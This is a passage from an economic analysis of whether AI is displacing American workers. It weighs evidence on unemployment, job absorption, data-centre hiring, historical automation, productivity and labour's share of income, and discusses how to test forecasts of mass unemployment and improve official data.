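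If employers could not find the workers they wanted, they should be raising wages faster. Wage growth has slowed instead, so demand for workers has probably weakened along with supply. AI may be part of the reason, but Goldman Sachs estimates that it results in 16,000 fewer new jobs a month, which is small compared with the effect of lower immigration in the table.

Rainey reports that the labour force shrank by a million over the year, but a change in method may explain the whole decline. January's new population estimates lowered participation by the equivalent of about 1.1 million people, so the decline may not mean that people gave up looking for work.

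### How much loss could be hidden

The payroll study can be used to estimate a rough upper limit on job losses among young workers. If about 12 million Americans aged 22 to 25 have jobs, and half of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022, a gap of 21 percentage points would mean about 1.3 million missing jobs. The gap in the American Community Survey, which runs only to 2024, would imply little more than 100,000. Even the higher figure does not measure how many people are out of work, because many people who failed to get an exposed job took another one.

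Displaced workers who did not find new jobs must be either unemployed, and so already in the official rate, or outside the labour force. Participation fell by 0.7 point over the past year, and the change in method does not explain 0.3 point of that fall, or about 800,000 people. Many of them will have retired. The gap between U-6 and the unemployment rate has also widened since November 2022, from about 3.1 points to 3.5, which adds roughly 700,000 people who want more work than they have.

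Counting all 1.5 million as unemployed because of AI would raise the unemployment rate from 4.0% to about 4.9%. This estimate is almost certainly too high, since it ignores retirement and counts part-time workers as jobless. It could be too low only if something else had drawn a similar number of people into work, which is possible given the rise in prime-age employment since 2022. Even so, unemployment of 10% would require about 10 million more people out of work than today. Losses on that scale are not missing from the unemployment rate, though a loss of several hundred thousand first jobs could be.

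## Whether other work is absorbing displaced workers

People who lose work to AI may be finding other work fast enough to keep the unemployment rate steady. The shadow-jobs argument holds only if they are, and if the work they find comes from the reserve of undone work.

A care home that takes on an extra aide because a former office clerk will work for less is drawing on that reserve of shadow jobs. A contractor that hires an electrician to wire a data centre is instead filling a new job created by AI companies' spending. These new jobs will go when the spending falls, whatever AI can do by then, while shadow jobs will go when AI can do them.

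### Whether exposed workers are changing jobs

If displaced workers are moving into other work, people should be leaving occupations exposed to AI for less exposed ones. Eckhardt and Goldschlag looked for such moves in their 2025 study and found even less evidence of them than of an effect on unemployment, according to the journalist Derek Thompson in *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People*.

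Ahn and Carollo found a similar pattern in more recent data. Moves from one job to another have fallen more among workers with high AI exposure and high adoption than among others, but exposed workers now change activities within their jobs more often. Ahn and Carollo think firms are reorganising work, and they cite a New York Fed survey in which firms were more likely to retrain workers in exposed occupations than to lay them off.

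Hiring figures would not count workers absorbed within their own firms, so weak hiring is less of a problem for the shadow-jobs argument than it seems. But someone who takes on new duties in the same job has not been displaced, at least not yet. Her employer may be keeping her busy while it finds out whether it still needs her, which would be closer to labour hoarding.

Ahn and Carollo also found some signs that workers are having difficulty moving to other jobs. Since the end of 2022, the chances of finding a job have become more unequal between workers, and AI exposure and adoption account for most of the increase. Using a model of how well jobseekers match the available jobs, they estimate that this has raised unemployment by 0.1 to 0.15 percentage points. Among people who changed jobs, wages grew faster where AI exposure was high but slower where adoption was high, so exposed workers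 do not seem to be crowding into worse jobs in large numbers.

Total employment may be steady because few workers have been displaced, so steady employment is not by itself evidence that other work is absorbing them. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) compared employment at Danish firms that first used AI in 2023 with each firm's own earlier path. By late 2025, employment at these firms had fallen behind that path by 11% more than at firms without AI. The whole gap came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent employees, which hired less, especially in occupations exposed to AI, but did not lay off more people.

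The shrinking firms employ so few people that total Danish employment hardly changed and other employers did not have to absorb many workers. The gap was still growing in 2025, which may be one reason Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect in Danish data that end in December 2024.

### The Economist's estimate of a million new jobs

In September 2026 The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse is postponed. An AI jobs boom is here* estimated that AI had created about one million American jobs, compared with roughly 200,000 layoffs attributed to AI since mid-2023.

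The estimate comes from comparing employment with a trend. The Economist found that five industries involved in building data centres, from electrical contracting to equipment manufacturing, had added about 320,000 more jobs since 2023 than wider trends in construction and manufacturing would suggest. If an industry with a million workers grows by 10% while the wider trend is 2%, for example, this method counts 80,000 extra jobs. The Economist also compared engineers, software developers, mathematicians and data scientists with professional workers in general, and found about 730,000 jobs above trend since 2022.

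This method counts all the extra growth in these industries and occupations, relative to the rest, as an effect of AI, whatever caused it. The Economist acknowledges that grid upgrades and new factories also needed workers, and that AI did not create all of the professional jobs. Still, other estimates are similar. The social network LinkedIn estimates that the United States gained nearly half a million data-centre jobs and about 640,000 AI-specific jobs between 2023 and 2025. Gad Levanon of the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, searched career histories for jobs that would not exist without AI and found roughly a million.

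Comparing a million new jobs with 200,000 layoffs is misleading because the second figure includes only losses that someone blamed on AI and leaves out people whom employers decided not to hire. The Economist also reports that since January 2023 employment has fallen by about 10% among customer-service workers and 15% among secretaries and administrative assistants. If each group began with about 3 million workers, that is roughly 750,000 jobs. AI did not cause all of these losses either, since secretarial work was shrinking long before ChatGPT. But if The Economist had counted losses as generously as it counted gains, the two totals might have been fairly close.

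Goldman Sachs economist Elsie Peng combined a score for how easily AI could replace workers in an occupation with an index of how much it could help them. She found that jobs were disappearing where replacement was likely and increasing where AI mainly helped, with losses slightly larger than gains.

The new jobs are also few compared with the shortfall in hiring. According to the World Economic Forum's *Jobs and the Future of Work* (2026), LinkedIn counted 1.3 million new roles such as AI engineer and more than 600,000 new data-centre jobs, but global hiring was still nearly 20% below its pre-pandemic level.

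Most of the jobs in The Economist's estimate involve building data centres, developing AI or adapting it for customers. These jobs may help explain why unemployment has stayed low, but they are not evidence that plenty of work was already waiting to be done, because they exist only as long as someone pays for AI.

### Whether data-centre jobs suit displaced workers

Few displaced secretaries could move quickly into wiring data centres, because an electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four or five years. Rapid pay growth suggests that few newcomers are entering electrical work. In the year to June 2026, according to The Economist, average hourly earnings rose by more than 13% in electrical-equipment manufacturing and nearly 8% among electrical contractors, far faster than in the economy as a whole. The chief executive of a transformer factory also indicated to Donald Leavens, an economist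 at the industry's trade association, that she most needed people to run her production lines.

Displaced office workers could still benefit indirectly. For example, a warehouse worker might take a construction job, and a former clerk might then take the warehouse job. Such chains could absorb many people, but no study discussed here has traced them.

The construction jobs will probably not last. The Dangerous Economist's *Data Centers Are a 'Gold Rush' for Construction Workers* (2025) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that data centres employ few workers once they are finished. Electricians therefore need another site each time they finish one, so the number of jobs depends on how fast companies keep building. Spending on data-centre construction ran at about $10 billion a year in 2021, according to the Federal Reserve (2026), and The Economist put it at more than $75 billion in September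 2026.

The Economist published its estimate before investors lost confidence that autumn. In November, the Reuters article *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* described worries about how companies were financing AI, what returns they would earn and whether data-centre construction would slow. Falling share prices make construction more expensive to finance, though they do not stop it by themselves.

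Even so, the direct effect on unemployment would be small. If all 320,000 extra workers lost their jobs and found nothing else, the rate would rise by less than 0.2 percentage points. Many of them would find other work, because the boom has probably priced out some other jobs. As data centres bid up electricians' pay, for example, some homeowners put off rewiring their houses, and they could afford it again if the pay fell. The greater danger is that a collapse in AI spending would cause a recession, in which firms might make the job cuts they had been delaying.

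### What workers report

Surveys are another way to find out whether people have moved. Jeff Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross, commissioned the polling company YouGov to survey 1,250 employed Americans between 30 July and 4 August 2026. Dixon's *How Many Jobs Might AI Replace* reports that about 3% said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023. About 6% said they had found a kind of job that did not exist before AI, such as AI data labeller, and 9% said they had gained a promotion or advancement related to AI.

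These results are hard to take literally. About 163 million Americans are in work, so 6% would be nearly 10 million people in new kinds of job. That is ten times The Economist's estimate of all the jobs AI has created. Many of the 6% had presumably found a fairly ordinary job that involves AI. The 3% who said they had lost a job to AI would be almost 5 million people, roughly 25 times the number of layoffs attributed to it. Only about 40 people in the sample gave that answer, so a few careless responses would make a large difference.

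Workers often do not know why they lost a job. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) compares two other surveys of laid-off workers to show how much their answers depend on what they are asked. In a Gallup survey, only 1% gave AI or automation as the main reason. In a commercial poll, 53% believed that AI or automation had contributed, but only 22% said their employer had confirmed it.

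Dixon points out that the people in his sample had chosen to join YouGov's panel and that none of them were jobless. Everyone who reported losing a job to AI was therefore back in work, so the survey cannot show what share of displaced workers found another job. The published results also do not show whether the new jobs paid less.

### Who found new work after earlier automation

Telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for young American women in the early twentieth century. Callers could not dial each other directly, so operators connected them by hand. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switches in over half of the US network, which eliminated most of these jobs.

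Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used the fact that cities automated in different years. They studied newcomers by comparing young women who entered the labour market before and after their city's first switch. They studied existing operators by linking women's records from one census to the next and comparing operators with closely matched working women, in cities that had automated and cities that had not.

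Automation did not reduce the newcomers' overall employment, because clerical jobs and lower-skilled service jobs, some of them new kinds of work, grew enough to make up for the lost operator jobs. Existing operators, however, were more likely to be in a lower-paid occupation or not working at all ten years later.

An economy can absorb a generation of workers while many of the people who lost their jobs never recover. Much of that harm might not show up in the unemployment rate.

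So far, the pattern with AI seems to be the reverse of the one in the telephone study. Existing staff are mostly keeping their jobs, while young people are finding it harder to enter exposed occupations. The study gives some reason for optimism about these young people, since they can train for something else. But many of the women who could no longer become operators took clerical jobs, and AI is now affecting clerical work at the same time as other office jobs.

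Other work absorbed displaced workers less fully when computers and industrial machines took over routine jobs. In the 2017 paper "Disappearing Routine Jobs", the economists Matias Cortes, Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu examined what people who would once have held those jobs were doing instead. Routine employment fell mainly among young and prime-age men with little education and women of similar ages with a middling level of education. These groups also accounted for much of the increase in people without jobs and in people doing low-paid manual work that is hard to automate, such as cleaning and personal care.

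When Cortes, Jaimovich and Siu simulated better automation technology on its own, it explained only a fairly small part of these changes, so automation may not have been the main cause. But if AI were displacing people in the same way, the prime-age employment rate should fall, and it is still high.

### How fast new kinds of work appear

Over several generations, new kinds of work have employed a very large number of people. In *New Frontiers* (2023), Autor and colleagues used the US Census Bureau's lists of job titles to find titles that were new in each period from 1940 to 2018. They estimated that about 60% of people employed in 2018, and 74% of professionals, worked under job titles that did not exist in 1940, as cited in *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026).

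The table, based on the same data, shows the new titles' share of employment at the end of several periods. The last column divides this share by the number of years in the period.

| Titles added during | Share of employment at the end | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1930s | 9.7% | 1.0% |
| 1940s | 26.7% | 2.7% |
| 1980s | 3.8% | 0.4% |
| 1990s | 11.4% | 1.1% |
| 2000–2018 | 9.9% | about 0.6% |

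The figure for the 1940s is too high, because the Census Bureau also reorganised its list. In other decades, new work has grown by at most about 1% of employment a year. In the illustrative timeline for shadow jobs, new jobs equal to 3.5% of the workforce would have to appear every year to keep unemployment flat indefinitely.

That comparison is rough. Counting new job titles misses growth in existing occupations, such as when an extra care aide fills a shadow job. Some new titles may also be new names for old work, and many of the people who hold them were never displaced. The measurements are uncertain too. Esposito and Zhang report that another economist, Lin, used a different set of lists and found that new work made up 8.2% of employment in 1990 and 4.4% in 2000, so the two measures differ on which decade created more new work.

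Esposito and Zhang, who both work at the AI company micro1, argue that new jobs appear in payroll statistics later than job losses do. An established software firm can start using AI to answer customers' questions almost immediately, but a founder who uses AI to write a new program still has to test it and find customers before hiring anyone.

In Esposito and Zhang's model, a sudden improvement in AI immediately reduces paid hours by 4.6%. If the same improvement spreads over seven years, hours fall by only about 0.25% and recover after about seven years. This is the reverse of the shadow-jobs argument, in which displaced workers are absorbed first and unemployment rises later. If Esposito and Zhang are right, unemployment is stable now mostly because adoption is slow, and running out of shadow jobs is unlikely to cause a jump later.

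Their historical evidence supports the first half of this sequence better than the second. Between 1982 and 1998 new firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year while existing firms shrank, but a firm in its first year can only add jobs, so this is weak evidence about automation. Comparing industries is more useful. By 1982 existing firms had lost more employment in industries with higher exposure to automation. By 1998 newer firms in those industries seemed to have made up much of the difference, but the estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be zero.

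Esposito and Zhang found no relationship in the AI era, up to early 2026, between an industry's exposure to AI and its job creation or job losses. Their model predicts this result, but they acknowledge that the data would look the same if AI had not affected employment at all.

### Evidence of unmet demand

If other work is absorbing displaced workers, the clearest sign would be growth in work that people already wanted done but could not afford. Legal help is a plausible example. According to The Economist, the number of paralegals rose by about 11% between 2023 and 2025 and the number of market-research analysts by 6%, while total employment rose by about 2.5%. AI may have made paralegals' and analysts' work cheap enough to attract new customers. But there is no evidence that displaced workers took these jobs, and they might be among the first of the new jobs to disappear because AI is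 already good at much of the work.

The furniture retailer IKEA is a more direct example. It introduced a customer-service chatbot in 2021, and by the summer of 2026 the chatbot was handling nearly three-quarters of the customers who used it. Trattner (2026), in *AI Didn’t Take Our Jobs. It Turned Them Into Checking*, reports that IKEA kept its 8,500 call-centre workers and retrained them over two years to deal with difficult cases and sell interior design by video.

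The video sales look like real shadow jobs, since IKEA could have offered this service more widely before but did so only once it had spare staff. The difficult cases are left over from the old job, and Trattner describes handling them as checking what the machine got wrong. But IKEA is one large company, and Trattner does not say how many of the 8,500 workers now sell designs.

AI may also be doing some of the work that nobody did before. In a Census Bureau survey that Noah Smith cites on his blog Noahpinion, 10% of firms using AI said it had performed a task an employee used to do, and 11% said it had introduced a task that nobody had been doing. Smith counts the 11% as evidence that AI creates tasks for people. That may be right in some firms, but the survey answer doesn't show whether a person or AI does the new task. If AI does it, less undone work is left for displaced workers.

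None of these studies measures the size of the reserve, and nobody else appears to have estimated it. Vacancy counts do not include it because employers do not advertise shadow jobs. An estimate would require knowing how many more people employers would hire at each lower wage, and how many of those jobs AI could not do more cheaply. A trial of the hiring subsidy that Leicht and Ball propose could help with the first number, for wages just below the going wage, by measuring how many jobs employers add at each level of subsidy.

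## How to tell a postponed forecast from a mistaken one

A postponed forecast is right about how AI will displace workers but sets the date too early, while a mistaken one is wrong about how it will happen, so waiting longer will not bring the displacement. Unemployment could easily be stable in late 2026 in either case.

### Why a stable rate cannot decide

Suppose that in 2022 someone thought three views equally likely: AI would put large numbers of people out of work by 2026 (fast displacement), it would do so later (postponed displacement), or it would never do so (mis-forecast). Suppose they also put the probability of unemployment staying stable through 2026 at 0.10 under fast displacement, 0.80 under postponed displacement and 0.95 under mis-forecast. Even the last figure is below 1 because an ordinary recession could have raised unemployment regardless of AI.

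Bayes' rule multiplies each view's starting probability by the probability of stability under that view, then divides by the total for all three. For postponed displacement, this gives

(1/3 × 0.80) / (1/3 × 0.10 + 1/3 × 0.80 + 1/3 × 0.95) = 0.43

Fast displacement drops to 5% and mis-forecast rises to 51%. The inputs are illustrative, so the table also shows results for other inputs.

| Change to the inputs | Fast displacement | Postponed displacement | Mis-forecast |
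|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 43% | 51% |
| Stability has a probability of 0.30 under fast displacement | 15% | 39% | 46% |
| Stability has a probability of 0.50 under postponed displacement | 6% | 32% | 61% |
| Postponed displacement starts at 60%, the others at 20% each | 3% | 70% | 28% |
| Mis-forecast starts at 60%, the others at 20% each | 3% | 21% | 76% |

Stable unemployment is strong evidence against fast displacement in every row, but it does little to decide between the other two views. People who started out favouring one of those two can reasonably still favour it.

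If a postponed forecast has no date, waiting distinguishes it from a mistaken one only slowly. If each further stable year still had a probability of 0.80 under postponed displacement and 0.95 under mis-forecast, it would take seven more such years for mis-forecast to become four times as likely as postponed displacement. A forecast with a date can be tested faster. If postponed displacement implied only a 10% chance that unemployment would still be stable at the end of 2030, and mis-forecast implied a 90% chance, four more stable years would reduce the probability of postponed displacement from 43% to less than 10%.

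Other evidence could change these probabilities faster. Suppose researchers found that workers displaced by AI were taking unusually large pay cuts in their next jobs. If this finding had a probability of 0.60 under either postponed or hidden displacement but only 0.15 under mis-forecast, the probability of postponed displacement would rise from 43% to about 70%. The finding would shift the odds between postponed displacement and mis-forecast as much as eight years of stable unemployment would, but in the opposite direction.

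### What each view predicts

The table compares the three views on six measures that could separate them better than the unemployment rate does.

| Measure | Fast displacement | Postponed displacement | Mis-forecast | Latest US reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers' pay in their next job | Large cuts, and many find no job | Cuts that grow from year to year | The usual loss after a layoff | None for workers displaced by AI |
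| Job-finding rate by former occupation | Already very low in exposed occupations | Falls in exposed occupations, then in others | Follows the business cycle in both | Fell in exposed occupations after 2022, began recovering in early 2026 |
| Vacancies in work that is hard to automate | Fill quickly, at falling pay | Fill more quickly, while pay lags | Follow the business cycle | No official count |
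| Productivity growth | Far above normal | Above normal, unless firms are hoarding workers | Normal or high | 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026 |
| Labour's share of income | Falls steeply | Falls before unemployment rises, unless firms are hoarding workers | Follows its earlier pattern, or falls slowly | 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Exposed employment during and after a recession | Falls before any recession | Falls more than other employment and does not recover | Falls and recovers much as in earlier recessions | No recession since ChatGPT's release |

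The most direct test of the shadow-jobs argument would be to measure what displaced workers earn in their next job. But people who lose their jobs often earn less afterwards even when AI isn't the cause, so researchers would have to compare displaced workers with people laid off from similar jobs in earlier years. They would also have to wait, because the people who take longest to find work may take the largest pay cuts and do not appear in the early data.

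Former programmers might find work more slowly because of high interest rates or a slump in the software industry. A later slowdown among former care assistants and warehouse workers, while the economy was growing, would be stronger evidence for the shadow-jobs argument, which predicts that displaced office workers will compete with them for jobs.

Vacancies in hard-to-automate work could fall because displaced workers are filling them or because employers need fewer people. Hiring and pay can help show which. If hiring rises while pay lags, more workers are probably arriving, whereas if both weaken, demand is probably falling. Data-centre construction complicates the test because it creates temporary vacancies for electricians.

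The next recession will be hard to interpret if a collapse in AI investment causes it. Technology firms would lay off many developers even if AI could do none of their work. Employment among bookkeepers and office clerks outside the technology industry would be better evidence of displacement, especially if it failed to recover after sales did.

### Productivity growth

Output per hour worked in American businesses outside farming grew by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. This rate is unremarkable, since it equals the average annual growth both since 1947 and since the end of 2019, according to the bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Growth was slower between 2007 and 2019, at 1.5% a year.

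The shadow-jobs timeline would require faster growth. In the timeline, AI takes over the work of 2% of the workforce each year, and the people it displaces produce something else. If their new work is worth 90% of their old pay, and pay is about 53% of output, total output rises by an extra

0.02 × 0.90 × 0.53 = 0.0095

or about 1% a year, before subtracting the cost of the AI. Hours worked stay the same, so productivity growth rises by about one percentage point. If displacement at that pace were already under way, productivity growth without AI would have to be only about 1.1%, lower than in either of the last two business cycles. That is possible but unlikely.

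Normal productivity growth is less of a problem for the recession argument. If a firm uses AI for a third of an accountant's work but keeps her on the same hours and gives her nothing else to do, its output per hour does not change. Widespread labour hoarding would therefore leave productivity growth looking normal until firms made their cuts.

High productivity growth would not prove displacement either. If AI made every worker 5% more productive and customers bought 5% more, employers would need as many workers as before. Productivity growth is better evidence of how much useful work AI is doing than of what happens to the people who used to do that work.

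Quarterly figures are also too erratic to show a turning point. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 0.8% in the first quarter of 2026, 1.4% in the second and 3.6% in the third, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Growth over the whole year had hardly changed, but someone looking only at the third quarter might conclude that an AI boom had begun.

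Even the improvement since 2019 may owe little to AI. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the gains largely predate the AI boom and attributes them to older kinds of automation, capital spending and firms cutting back after hiring too many people in the pandemic (Roytburg, 2026, *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*).

### Labour's share of income

In the third quarter of 2026, wages and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income earned from producing goods and services. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that 2026 is on course to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929. A narrower measure from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which covers businesses outside farming, was 52.8% in the second quarter, the lowest since 1947.

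The record low in labour's share of income is weak evidence that AI is replacing workers, because the decline began long before AI could have caused it. The New York Fed's *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026) found that the share was close to 63% for much of the late twentieth century and began a sustained decline in the early 2000s. It held steady in the 2010s, then fell again to 1.6 percentage points below its pre-pandemic level.

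The New York Fed's economists also checked whether the latest fall in labour's share was unusual. Before 2000, the share typically rose in a recession, fell during the recovery and rose again later in the expansion. Since the pandemic, it has so far followed the early part of that pattern. Almost all of the latest fall came from lower shares within industries, rather than from output moving to industries that spend less on labour. The same was true around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09.

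This result does not rule out AI, which could also lower labour's share within industries, but it means the recent fall needs no new explanation. AI will become a more plausible cause if labour's share keeps falling late in a long expansion, the stage at which it recovered before 2000. Even then the evidence would be weak, because the share recovered little in the two expansions before the pandemic.

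Inflation can lower the share too, as the economist Jared Bernstein explains on his blog, econjared, in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* Labour's share is total pay divided by the value of output, so its approximate percentage change is

change in labour's share = pay growth − inflation − productivity growth

where pay is measured per hour. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, hourly pay grew by 3.7%, consumer prices by about 3.8% and productivity by 2.2%. These figures imply that labour's share fell by about 2.3%, or 1.2 percentage points. With inflation of 2% and the same growth in pay and productivity, it would have fallen by only 0.5%. The calculation is rough, because the share depends on the prices of what firms produce, which can differ from consumer prices when oil is expensive.

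Labour's share has also fallen less than the shadow-jobs argument would imply if most of the new jobs came from wage adjustment. In the timeline without extra spending, pay falls by about 5% in the first year relative to the value of what workers produce. That would cut labour's share by more than 2.5 percentage points in one year, compared with 1.6 points over several years in the New York Fed's data. If most of the new jobs came from higher spending instead, the fall could be much smaller and hard to distinguish from the existing trend.

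Workers can also earn more while getting a smaller share of income. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models an economy in which output depends on physical capital, human labour and AI. In the model, σ measures how easily AI can substitute for labour, and α is physical capital's share of income. More AI lowers labour's share if σ is above 1, and raises wages if σ is below 1/α. If α is one-third, wages rise while labour's share falls when σ is between 1 and 3.

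In the model's baseline, 10% more AI lowers labour's share by about 1% (not one percentage point) and raises wages. A falling share therefore shows that more of the gains from growth are going to the owners of capital, but not that workers are losing jobs or pay. This shift matters for the shadow-jobs argument because absorption depends partly on what those owners buy.

### Rules for judging a late forecast

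Anyone whose forecast fails can say it was merely early. To make that claim testable, a forecaster needs to publish a fixed deadline, a mechanism, signs that should appear before the deadline, and a result that would count against the forecast, all before the evidence arrives. A forecaster who later moves the deadline has made a new forecast, and the old one still counts as wrong.

A forecast needs a probability as well as a deadline. Two people can both say that mass unemployment "could" arrive by 2030 when one thinks the chance is 60% and the other 10%. The Brier score, a common way of grading forecasts, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. If mass unemployment did not arrive, a 60% forecast would score 0.36 and a 10% forecast 0.01. Amodei's forecast has a deadline of May 2030 but no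 probability, so nobody can score it this way.

Stating the mechanism matters because a forecast can fail at different steps. Forecasts of mass unemployment usually assume that AI becomes able to do most office work, that employers use it to replace people, and that those people cannot find other jobs. If AI is still not reliable enough in 2030, the first step will have failed but the later ones will remain untested, which is not strong evidence of a mis-forecast. If employers have replaced large numbers of people with AI and those people have found decent jobs, the evidence of a mis-forecast is strong, because the mechanism itself is wrong.

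The shadow-jobs argument has a clear mechanism but no deadline. One testable version starts the timeline in December 2026, which implies an unemployment rate of about 8% at the end of 2030. Under this version, about 7 million people should have moved from jobs that AI took over into other work by the end of 2028. Hiring should be well above its present level, pay in these workers' new jobs should be lagging unless spending has risen a lot, and productivity growth should be about a percentage point higher than it would otherwise be. If none of this has happened by then, we can conclude that this version is wrong without waiting until 2030.

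The signs might instead appear without the rise in unemployment. In that case displaced workers would be finding shadow jobs, but the reserve would be larger than assumed or would be refilling. Defenders could reasonably set one new deadline if they also estimated the reserve's size and explained how they reached that estimate. If unemployment still hadn't risen by then, the idea that the reserve runs out would be much less credible.

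Unemployment could also rise without workers first moving into other jobs. Forecasters of mass unemployment would then be right about the outcome, but shadow jobs would not explain why it came late.

The deadline for the recession argument has to depend on when a recession starts. A reasonable test would compare employment in AI-exposed occupations with other employment, from a year before the recession to two years after it ends. If exposed employment falls no further than other employment, or regains its earlier share by the end of that period, that counts against the argument. A larger fall in exposed occupations would be unusual for a recession.

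The argument also needs a test that does not depend on a recession, or its supporters could defend it indefinitely. Researchers could ask firms how many of the hours they pay for are unnecessary, as Fay and Medoff did in the 1980s, and how many of those hours AI has freed. If firms reported very few unnecessary hours, a recession would expose few surplus workers. Goldman Sachs expects AI displacement to have a larger impact after 2027, so a survey in 2027 would be useful whether or not its timing is right.

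The claim that nothing unusual will happen should meet the same standard. In Berger's version, unemployment will not stay as high as it was in 2009–13 for more than five years. If unemployment reached 10% in January 2028 and stayed there, it would take until 2033 to prove him wrong. His claim is clear, but it needs earlier signs that could count against it.

Two explanations that do not involve AI can be tested. If a single drop in hiring caused the employment gap between young workers in exposed jobs and those in other jobs, the gap should stop growing by about 2027. If high interest rates hurt exposed occupations, those occupations should recover when rates fall. If the gap were still growing in 2028 and unemployment in exposed occupations were rising despite lower interest rates and a growing economy, that would be strong evidence that something unusual was happening.

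These signs would not by themselves show that mass unemployment was coming. A few occupations could suffer lasting harm while national unemployment stayed low, and Berger himself expects a good deal of disruption. So anyone who claims that nothing unusual will happen should say whether they mean no mass unemployment or no serious harm to any large group of workers.

### Indicators that Carnegie proposes

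*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), published in April by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, discusses what data could help settle the argument. It divides the participants into three camps. The "alarmed" expect AI to replace much white-collar labour within about a decade, the "patient" expect slow change over several decades, and the "excited" expect AI to create more work for people than it removes.

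He points out that the camps could be right at different times. Slow adoption might prove the patient camp right for some years, until a breakthrough realized the fears of the alarmed or the hopes of the excited. If the fears came true, the mass unemployment that was forecast would only have been postponed.

Tawil recommends tracking three kinds of data:

- **Capability and reliability:** tests of AI on real work and long tasks, measures of how consistently it performs, and experiments on whether it makes workers more productive.
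- **Adoption by the first firms to use AI:** business spending on AI, the kinds of work firms use it for, junior hiring in exposed professions, and financial markets. Tawil warns that the last two may be noisy.
- **Whether AI helps or replaces workers:** pay and output in the most affected jobs, how people spend their working time, and the skills that job advertisements ask for.

Capability data are the most plentiful, but different tests can give very different results. Tawil cites two from March 2026. In OpenAI's GDPval test, which uses work tasks that take professionals seven hours on average, judges rated GPT-5.4's work at least as good as a person's 83% of the time. In the Remote Labor Index, which uses larger freelance projects, the best AI system met the human standard on only 4.17% of them. Much stronger models have come out since, but the gap between these results shows how easily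 a forecaster could pick a test after the fact to fit an argument.

Capability tests can show whether the first step of a forecast has happened, and adoption data can help show whether the second has. Only the third kind of data is relevant to whether a forecast of mass unemployment gets the mechanism right, and it leaves out what happens to people after they lose their jobs. Tawil's list would be more useful if it included displaced workers' next jobs and pay.

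He also asks researchers to choose thresholds that would trigger stronger government action, but he does not propose any numbers. It would help to choose them in advance, just as a forecaster should name signs in advance, because governments could otherwise explain away each bad reading as noise or treat one bad month as the start of a crisis.

### Gaps in the official data

Official statistics are better at measuring changes in employment than at explaining them. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Will we know when AI is taking our jobs?*, notes that a loss of 57,000 technology jobs does not mean that AI displaced 57,000 software developers. Employers' reports to the government also leave out why employment changed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Employer Reports in Understanding Labor Markets*.

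The government's main measure of AI adoption is a Census Bureau survey that asks businesses whether they use AI. Tawil objects that a yes-or-no answer does not show how a business uses AI or how much. A firm where one employee drafts emails with a chatbot gives the same answer as a firm that has automated its whole accounts department.

The household survey is too small to follow exposed workers closely. The most exposed 4% of the labour force would contribute only about 2,000 people, of whom perhaps 80 would be unemployed in a given month. If 23% of those 80 found work, the monthly job-finding rate would depend on fewer than 20 people. Researchers can combine many months of data, but then they detect a change much later.

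The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that the survey samples 60,000 households, the same number as in 1981, although the population it covers has grown by 61%. Population growth hardly reduces the survey's precision, which depends mainly on how many people answer. Falling response rates are a more serious problem. The Bureau and the Census Bureau are preparing to let people answer online, but they have not yet been able to do the necessary field testing.

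Most efforts to improve the data are still proposals. FedScoop reported that a spending law for 2026 encouraged the Bureau of Labor Statistics to evaluate AI's effects on jobs. In March a group of senators asked for further steps, including special rounds of AI questions in the household survey, according to Senator Warner's office (2026). A bill that Senator Kelly's office (2026) summarised in June would add AI questions to the Census Bureau's business survey every quarter for ten years and require an annual report on AI and the workforce.

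The Labor Department has also asked technology companies for data to supplement its own, and the Federal Reserve's chairman, Kevin Warsh, has set up a task force on new data sources, according to Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026). Company data could arrive sooner and be more detailed than survey data. But AI companies have an interest in how the public sees their products, and they know more about what people do with AI than about what happens to the workers it replaces.

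The government's monthly survey of vacancies, hires and layoffs does not record occupations. Adding them would be a cheaper improvement, and the Congressional Research Service reports that some people have suggested it. Researchers could then see whether hiring was falling in jobs exposed to AI and whether vacancies in hard-to-automate jobs were filling faster.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* proposes adding three questions on AI use to the household survey, to be asked every month. The answers would let researchers compare workers who use AI with similar workers who do not, as the Danish studies did. The think tank also wants AI questions in a new long-term survey of young Americans that begins in 2027, and it warns that work on the questionnaire has already started. That survey could follow graduates who never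 get a first job in an exposed occupation, who are missed when researchers classify people by their last job.
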